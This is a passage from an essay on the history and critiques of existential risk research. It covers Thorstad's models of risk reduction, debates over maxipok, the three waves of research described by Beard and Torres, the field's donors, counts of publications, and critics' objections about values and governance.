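Now suppose that people halve this century's risk to 10% but can't change any later risk. The chance of surviving the century rises from 80% to 90%. If humanity does survive, it gets this century's v and still has a future worth 4v ahead of it, which makes 5v:

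90% × 5v = 4.5v

Halving this century's risk gains half a century's worth of value, and removing it entirely gains a full century's worth. Whatever the risk per century, removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains f × v, where v is the value of one century. If the risk is 2% a century, for example, halving this century's risk raises the value of the future from 49v to 49.5v. A higher risk gives people more to remove now, but it also means that whoever they save will probably die in a later disaster.

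In this model, a higher estimate of extinction risk therefore doesn't strengthen the case for preventing extinction. It weakens the case if one compares reductions of equal size in percentage points. Taking one point off a 20% risk gains 0.05v, compared with 0.5v for a 2% risk.

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad also denied that Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives was a conservative estimate, partly because it ignores the risks humanity will face in later centuries. If a billion people live in each century, even a constant risk of 1% a century would cut the expected number of future lives to about 10¹¹. Lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save about 1,000 lives, compared with the hundred million Bostrom calculated.

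Thorstad tried several changes to the model in *High risk, low reward* to see whether they would restore the astronomical figures. The table gives the gain from cutting this century's risk, initially 20%, by a tenth. In the fourth row, the cut also applies to every later century.

| Assumption | Gain |
|---|---|
| Every century has the same value | 0.1v |
| The Nth century is worth N times as much as this one | 0.5v |
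| The Nth century is worth N² times as much | 4.5v |
| People cut the risk by a tenth in every century | about 0.6v |
| Risk falls to 0.1% a century after 2 centuries | 16v |
| Risk falls to 0.1% a century after 20 centuries | 0.4v |
| Risk falls to 0.01% a century after 2 centuries | 160v |

Neither growth nor a permanent cut in risk helps much. The large gains appear only when the danger soon passes.

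### High risk now, low risk later

Many people who worry about existential risk expect the danger to pass. Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", when a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it. If humanity survives that period, it may be safe for a very long time. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% in each century afterwards. If v is the value of one century, halving this century's risk then gains about 80v, compared with 0.5v if the risk stayed at 20% in every later century.

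This answers Thorstad only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. *High risk, low reward* compares someone who faces a 20% daily chance of dying over a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person should spend heavily on staying alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so would be wiser to enjoy the time left.

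The danger currently comes from new technology, and more is coming, so anyone who expects humanity to become safer has to explain what will change. In 2013, Bostrom gave several reasons why the risk could fall. He expected that living on many planets would offer protection, that fewer dangerous technologies would be left to discover, and that superintelligent advisers could foresee threats.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad found few details about how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so sharply. He considered unity as an example. If the whole world united, a government that now protects 5% of the world's population would have twenty times as many people to protect. By his reckoning, unity could make survival at most about twenty times as important to that government, which is far less than the argument needs. For India or China, with over 15%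 of the world's population each, the increase would be less than sevenfold.

He was more impressed by an economic model from Leopold Aschenbrenner. As societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Thorstad objected that in the model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction think it comes from technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the cost to others. And safety technology can be dangerous, since a machine for deflecting asteroids can also be used to steer one into the Earth.

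Thorstad set aside the possibility that artificial intelligence will end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single system, because he thought the question too large for one article. This leaves a considerable gap, as some people expect lasting safety because they think such a system will take control.

Even the lower risks in the table are too high for the futures Bostrom had in mind. At a risk of 0.1% a century, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years. To have a 37% chance of lasting a billion years, it would need to reduce the risk to about one in ten million a century.

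Nobody knows what the later risk will be, however, and this uncertainty strengthens Bostrom's argument. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever, and a 1% chance that it falls to one in ten million per century after this one. Halving this century's risk then gains about 10,000v, nearly all of it from the 1% chance. Rejecting this result would require extreme confidence that no long period of safety is coming, and Thorstad's objections don't justify that much confidence. But the result depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks the most optimistic scenario is, and there is very little evidence about that.

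Others have questioned the model's starting figures. A 2006 government review of climate economics used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or 9.5% a century. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high. If he is right, removing each percentage point of risk is worth about ten times as much. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extended the model to more complicated patterns of risk and growth to see when prevention should be a global priority.

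### Is survival the only thing worth improving?

Maxipok also has critics who care about the long-run future as much as Bostrom did. MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), imagined a world in which small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. Governments can form a strong world government, which would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5%. If a free future is worth 100, the expected values are:

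without a world government: 99% × 100 = 99

with a world government: 100% × 95 = 95

Under maxipok, the world government is the better choice, because a loss of 5% is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. But taking the risk has the higher expected value.

Bostrom had anticipated this difficulty. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If almost every surviving civilisation ends up close to the best possible future, survival is nearly all that matters. He suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best path over time.

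*Beyond Existential Risk* disputes this. A dictator who ruled for ever might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. Different groups might also divide up space, and some would use their share much better than others. The total value of the future could then fall anywhere between worthless and ideal, and a small change in how space is divided would matter a great deal without being a catastrophe.

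Bostrom's view might still hold if there is an upper limit on value. If a happy, peaceful civilisation on one planet were already nearly as good as any future could be, most surviving civilisations would come close to the maximum. An upper limit would also solve the problem of Pascal's mugger, since he could no longer promise a big enough reward. But MacAskill and Assadi found it implausible that badness has a limit too. If badness has no limit, a tiny chance of a future full of suffering could outweigh all the good that survival might bring, and promoting extinction could be one of the best things to do.

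They thought that permanent changes short of catastrophe were at least as likely this century as extinction. For example, advanced artificial intelligence might enforce a constitution indefinitely, or the first settlers of a star system might be able to defend it forever. They recommended working on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, including who may claim resources in space and what rights digital minds should have.

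In *Against Maxipok*, an online discussion of the article, one reader replied that most permanent changes with predictable effects would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. They would then be existential catastrophes, which anyone following maxipok would already try to prevent. The reader also objected that MacAskill and Assadi had tested a reworded version of the rule. Under their version, in the decisions that matter most for the long-run future, any action that is close to the best overall must also do nearly as much good as possible through reducing existential risk. That is a stronger claim than Bostrom's rule of thumb, which can hold despite some exceptions.

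The number of exceptions depends on whether futures really fall into two groups, which nobody knows. The world government example alone shows that people should check for large side effects before following the rule. Greaves and Tarsney raise a related doubt in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They find that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, which leaves open how much a society should invest in the far future.

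Maxipok still has a practical advantage over its proposed replacement. People who disagree about religion, politics and the good life can work together to prevent an engineered plague, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values and institutions should last forever.

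## How did the founders' outlook shape the field, and what do critics say?

The people who built the field agreed about values far more than people in general do. Many of the earliest were transhumanists or utilitarians, and many who joined in the 2010s came from effective altruism. Beard and Torres organise their history around these changes, dividing the research into three waves: a transhumanist one that began with Bostrom's 2002 paper, an effective altruist one that grew after 2009, and a more recent one whose members study how global systems fail.

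Torres is both a critic and a historian of the field. Torres earlier defined existential risk much as a transhumanist would, as the permanent loss of our chance to use the resources of space "to create astronomical amounts of those things that we find valuable". In 2021 Torres published the essay "Against Longtermism". Beard works at CSER, and both Beard and Torres place themselves in the systems-based wave. Their history is therefore partly an argument for their own approach, although they say the effective altruist approach also offers valuable insights.

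### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres distinguish the waves mainly by values and methods. The row on money adds what is known about the income of FHI and CSER.

| | Transhumanist | Effective altruist | Systems-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Total utilitarianism and a posthuman future | Doing the most good, with growing weight on the far future | Several ethical views, with more concern for people now alive |
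| Methods | Tracing each danger from cause to catastrophe; arguments from our place in history | Expected value, numerical estimates, comparison of causes | Studying hazards together with the weaknesses of societies |
| Money | James Martin's gift and grants for human enhancement | Open Philanthropy and other donors close to the movement | Templeton, and some effective altruist donors |

Transhumanists had a particular reason to study danger, because the technologies they hoped would lengthen life and raise intelligence were also among those most likely to kill everybody. Gene editing might slow ageing, but it could also help someone make a pathogen worse than any in nature. Bill Joy had wanted people to give up such research. That would also have meant giving up the posthuman future, so Bostrom and his colleagues looked for ways to develop the technologies safely. Beard and Torres think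 this outlook drove away potential allies. If researchers say they want to fill space with enormous numbers of posthumans, most people will find the project absurd, whatever the merits of the argument.

Effective altruists at first raised money mainly to fight poverty and diseases such as malaria. Some then argued that most of the people they could help did not exist yet. Because they compared causes partly by how neglected each was, the most likely danger did not have to be the top priority. Suppose nuclear war is five times as likely as an engineered pandemic to end humanity, but a million dollars would remove ten times as large a share of the pandemic risk, because so few people work on it. The money would then do twice as much good if spent on preventing pandemics. Reasoning like this led the movement to emphasize AI and biological threats.

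Researchers also made more use of numbers. They surveyed experts, built simple models and published their personal estimates, reasoning that a person can give anything a probability and revise it as evidence comes in. Some asked whether survival was enough. The Foundational Research Institute, a small group close to the movement, worried about futures that contain suffering on an astronomical scale. Humanity might avoid extinction and settle the universe but still create more misery than happiness.

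The systems-based researchers started from a different question. In 2014 Seth Baum and the earth-system modeller Itsuki Handoh asked how much change humanity could absorb before the harm became irreversible. They combined research on global catastrophes with the idea of planetary boundaries, which are limits on how far people can safely disturb the climate and other natural systems. Liu, Lauta and Maas, who wrote about "boring apocalypses", borrowed three terms from disaster studies. In a volcanic winter, the hazard is the eruption, the vulnerability is people's dependence on harvests, and the exposure is the loss of sunlight that connects the two. A small hazard can bring down an already fragile society, so someone who looks only for dangers big enough to kill everyone may miss it.

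Beard and Torres warn that the waves overlap and are not social groups or schools. None has replaced another, and many researchers have worked in more than one without feeling that they had changed their minds. Baum and Handoh's paper, for instance, appeared three years before Open Philanthropy's first grant to FHI. In 2025 the transhumanist Anders Sandberg worked with Beard and two of the critics discussed below, Luke Kemp and Tom Hobson, on a paper about how failing systems contribute to global catastrophe.

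### Donors and new centres

Baum helped found the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, a year before the Cambridge founders announced CSER. The Future of Life Institute followed in 2014, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, under Hilary Greaves, in 2018. Beard and Torres credit effective altruists with helping to found CSER and the next two centres. The movement also supported FHI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), and policy organisations that work on nuclear weapons, health security and new technology. The amount of support varied widely. Much of CSER's early money, for instance, came from Templeton, which is not an effective altruist donor.

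Cremer and Kemp estimate that institutions in the field have received hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropic money. At FHI, such money paid for a much larger staff, whose biggest team worked on AI governance.

However, the donors did not create the interest in AI, since Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* three years before Open Philanthropy first funded FHI. The money mostly let the institute hire more people to work on subjects its founders had already chosen. It may also have discouraged dissent. Beard and Torres suggest that some researchers kept criticism to themselves for fear that donors would move their money elsewhere. This is hard to check because there is usually no record of papers that researchers decided not to write.

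### Dung beetles, genocide and 3,437 documents

Bostrom used insects to illustrate academic neglect of human extinction, starting with the dung fly in 2002. In 2013 he reported that Scopus, a large database of academic papers, listed 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods repeated the search in March 2020 for *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021). They added other search terms and a second database, JSTOR, which mainly covers the humanities and social sciences.

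| Search term | Scopus, 2013 (Bostrom) | Scopus, 2020 | JSTOR, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | fewer than 50 | 100 | 66,809 |
| Dung beetles | 900 | 2,103 | not given |
| Genocide | not given | 7,166 | 43,926 |
| Extinction | not given | 138,280 | 134,089 |

By Bostrom's own comparison, human extinction was no less neglected as a research topic in 2020. The number of papers on it had at least doubled, but so had the number on dung beetles, which still outnumbered them by 21 to one. However, the comparison measures how often people use a phrase, and someone writing about nuclear winter or smallpox can help to prevent human extinction without mentioning it.

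Schuster and Woods wanted to show that Bostrom's choice of words hid a great deal of relevant research. The 7,166 papers are good evidence that scholars have studied the destruction of peoples at length, but not that anyone had studied the destruction of all humanity, which is the gap Bostrom complained about. The JSTOR figure for human extinction also looks too high, because it is half the figure for extinction alone. The search probably picked up any text containing both words, such as an article about human hunters and the extinction of the mammoth. Each database returned only a little over 100 results for "existential risk".

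Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) made a much more careful count in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. Some were unrelated to the field, since people also write about existential risks to a patient or an industry. The team used software to sort the documents into clusters that cited many of the same sources, then read titles and abstracts and removed the irrelevant clusters. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

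The number of documents rose from about ten in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI accounts for about a quarter of each year's publications, and climate change for slightly less. Pandemics, governance and transhumanism each form a cluster, and research on how to feed people after a global disaster has formed another since 2015. In 2020, output fell in most subjects but rose in pandemic research, probably because researchers switched to COVID-19.

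Nuclear war has no cluster, although it was the danger that first made scientists worry about human extinction. In the United Nations digital library, by contrast, it accounts for 69% of the mentions of existential hazards, according to a study that Jehn and colleagues cite. They suggest that researchers on nuclear war had formed their own community long before Bostrom and others introduced the field's terms, and never needed them. A search for those terms therefore misses many people who do relevant work without using them. It also misses much of the technical research on AI safety, which appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum instead of in journals. AI's share of the field's work is probably well above a quarter.

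### Whose values?

Cremer and Kemp first published their criticism of the field's outlook in 2021. They used the term "techno-utopian approach" for the mix of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and longtermism that they found in the field's most widely read texts. They accept that individual authors may hold only some of these views, but they object that the field claims to work on behalf of humanity when hardly anyone outside it holds all three.

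As evidence, they cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% were men and the median age was in the early thirties. Many people would also reject Bostrom's view that permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe even in a fair and sustainable society.

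The surveys are weaker evidence than they look. Philosophers don't agree on any moral theory, so every rival to utilitarianism might fail the same test. The members of a transhumanist association in 2007 are also a poor guide to who works in the field now. Cremer and Kemp say that an unpopular view may be correct, but they mainly object to relying on a single one when the decisions affect everyone.

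One reply from within the field is that its practical advice doesn't require unusual ethics. Baum argued in 2015 that concern for the near future is enough to justify most measures against global catastrophes, though a few make sense only to someone who cares about the far future. A government can store food or watch for new diseases without taking a view on posthumans. This is a strong reply on policy, but it does less to defend the priority Bostrom gave to existential risk over every other cause, because that priority depends on counting future lives.

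Ord tried to make the definition more neutral by leaving humanity's potential unspecified. He wants people to make the world safe first and then take their time deciding together what to do with the future, a period he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe without knowing what it is. They concede that Ord's approach works well for an asteroid strike, which would remove many options that almost anyone would value. But it works badly for a permanent end to technological progress, which some people would see as a disaster and others as a reasonable choice.

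Cremer and Kemp propose separating the scientific question of how likely a global catastrophe or human extinction is from the ethical questions of how bad extinction would be and which kinds of society are worth having. This could prevent some misunderstandings. For example, journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction, although it also covers permanent collapse and dystopia. Cremer and Kemp recognise that the separation can't be complete, because anyone who weighs a safety measure against its side effects has to decide what is worth protecting.

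The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres went further in a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*. They grouped transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, traced them back to twentieth-century eugenics, and argued that they are driving the race to build artificial general intelligence. Some of the founders' writing lends some support to the link with eugenics. Bostrom's 1996 email about race is harder to excuse than his 2002 list of dangers. That list included "dysgenic pressures", the idea that a population's inherited abilities might decline, although he expected technology to make the issue irrelevant before it did any harm.

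But the origins of an idea don't determine whether it is true. Russell and Sagan worried about human extinction without belonging to any of these movements. Some early books on environmental collapse were also full of racial prejudice, as Beard and Torres point out, but people still take soil erosion seriously. The history is more useful for showing which assumptions to check, such as whose abilities people have in mind when they talk about improving humanity.

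### Which disasters count?

In his 2002 grid, Bostrom classed genocide as "local" and gave the destruction of several American Indian nations as an example. Schuster and Woods think this is both callous and mistaken. People who commit genocide want to remove some ways of being human from the world for good, which sounds like a permanent loss of potential. Schuster and Woods quote the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who believed that totalitarian movements try to transform human nature itself. They also cite Kyle Powys Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar who observes that Indigenous peoples have already lived through much of what others fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration. On this view, researchers who call such events local also ignore what the survivors learned.

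Bostrom could answer that the grid sorts disasters by how many people they affect and doesn't rank the victims. He called such events tragic, and Schuster and Woods accept that he doesn't deny past suffering. A category for threats to the whole species is useful only if it leaves out threats to part of it. This defends the grid well enough, but the criticism does threaten maxipok, the rule Bostrom combined with the grid. Someone who followed that rule with a limited budget would put a small reduction in existential risk ahead of preventing a genocide, unless the genocide also made an existential catastrophe more likely.

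The field could learn from research on genocide even if Bostrom's classification is right. Torres has written about people who might destroy the world if they had the means, including apocalyptic terrorists and those who believe ending humanity would be moral. Historians of genocide have long studied how such beliefs spread and how ordinary officials come to take part in mass killing. Jehn and colleagues identified ten clusters, none of which is about genocide.

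Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and campaigner on population issues, thinks the field neglects slow dangers. According to Beard and Torres, she argues that researchers prefer "sexy" risks, which strike suddenly, fit neatly into an academic discipline and come from technology, a flattering reminder of human cleverness. "Unsexy" risks build up gradually, cut across disciplines and result from ordinary behaviour such as having children and earning a living. Her examples include soil erosion, overfishing, freshwater shortages and overpopulation. People get used to each stage of the decline, so damage can accumulate without causing much alarm.

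Kuhlemann also disagrees with Bostrom about why extinction would be bad. She thinks the reason is the harm to living people, and she considers the loss of future generations irrelevant. If she is right, killing 99% of humanity is almost as bad as killing everyone, and there is little reason to concentrate on the few dangers that could cause extinction.

An effective altruist would probably reply that many scientists already study soil, fisheries and water, so an extra researcher can do more elsewhere. Slow problems also give people time to notice and change course. Overpopulation, one of Kuhlemann's examples, supports this point against her. In 1968 Paul and Anne Ehrlich warned that it could lead to hundreds of millions of deaths from starvation, but higher crop yields helped to prevent famine on that scale. Kuhlemann is more convincing about ecosystems. Jehn and colleagues found little research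 on ecological collapse as a possible global catastrophe, although scientists have written a lot about it in other contexts.

### Who decides?

Cremer and Kemp also object to how few people have influence over the field. Most of it is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and it depends heavily on very rich donors, who often hold advisory positions. They don't accept the defence that scholars only offer ideas while governments make the decisions. They argue that researchers in the field deliberately seek influence and sometimes get it, as when a report by the UN Secretary-General referred to existential risks.

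It is easier to show that the field depends on donors than to show what effect this has. Open Philanthropy paid for the study by Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, which recommends more research on dangers other than AI. A donor determined to silence critics would be unlikely to fund such a study, but one grant is no evidence about the proposals that donors rejected. Donors can also change what a field studies without silencing anyone, by paying for more jobs in one subject than in another.

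Who decides matters most when researchers propose new powers for governments. In his article on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom considered constant surveillance of everyone as a possible defence against technologies that would let individuals cause mass destruction. Cremer and Kemp warn that an authoritarian state could take over such a system.

Hobson and Olaf Corry made a broader objection in *Global Policy* in 2023. They argued that anyone who claims to act for humanity also belongs to a country or group with particular interests, and that people have often committed violence in the name of humanity or civilisation. Emergency measures against a global threat could therefore end up serving the most powerful states. The same year, Corry and Duncan McLaren similarly feared that governments would use climate change to justify crackdowns on protesters and migrants.

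Bostrom's best defence is that his argument was conditional. He asked what survival would require if a sufficiently dangerous technology existed, without claiming that one does. He also has reason to fear surveillance, since a permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe by his definition. And countries can sometimes limit a danger by treaty, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention, without giving anyone emergency powers. This doesn't fully answer Hobson and Corry, because treaties take years to negotiate, and in the hardest case Bostrom described in 2002, a few countries refused to cooperate and time was short.

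### What changed, and what didn't

Many of these critics work in or close to the field. Kemp and Hobson have both worked at CSER, and Hobson and Beard edited the anthology that contains the current version of Cremer and Kemp's chapter. The critics' closeness to the field may help explain why they have had more success changing its methods than changing who belongs to it.

Research on how dangers combine is now well established. Examples include CSER's 2018 classification and the 2025 paper by Sandberg, Kemp and others. Researchers have also formed closer links with people who prepare for ordinary disasters. In their 2025 review, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, CSER researchers Sundaram and Mani thank staff of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council for their help.

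Many researchers now prefer the term "global catastrophic risk" to "existential risk", and Jehn and colleagues recommend it for the field as a whole. They do so mainly because writers use it in more or less one sense, so a search for it finds the right documents. The US government has also used the broader term, in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which led the research organisation RAND to assess six dangers: AI, asteroids and comets, abrupt climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

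Critics have done little to reduce the field's attention to AI, which Jehn and colleagues say has grown over time. Cremer and Kemp complained that researchers favoured AI because they could tell a more complete story about it than about dangers supported by better evidence, such as climate change. This complaint was more persuasive in 2021, before researchers had such capable systems to test.

The field's membership is still narrow. Jehn and colleagues used first names to guess authors' gender, and estimated that about 75% are men. None of the ten most prolific authors is a woman. Authors in the United States and Britain produce around 60% of the publications, and very few authors live outside the rich countries of the OECD. Beard and Torres had hoped that a more diverse field would bring in a wider range of ethical views, but new subjects don't seem to bring in new kinds of people automatically.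 Research on food security and global resilience fits the systems-based approach well, yet about 85% of its authors are men. Only research on pandemics and biotechnology comes close to having equal numbers of men and women.

Jehn and his colleagues propose mentoring programmes, regional research centres and funding for people outside the countries that dominate the field. These would make it easier to join for someone in Nairobi or Jakarta, who currently has few places to apply. But the proposals wouldn't give the public a say in the field's recommendations, which was Cremer and Kemp's most ambitious demand. Psychologists such as Lucius Caviola and Stefan Schubert have surveyed ordinary people about extinction and the value of future lives. Cremer and Kemp call this a commendable start, but they want citizens to deliberate about which risks are worth taking. In a survey, researchers choose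 the questions and decide what to do with the answers.
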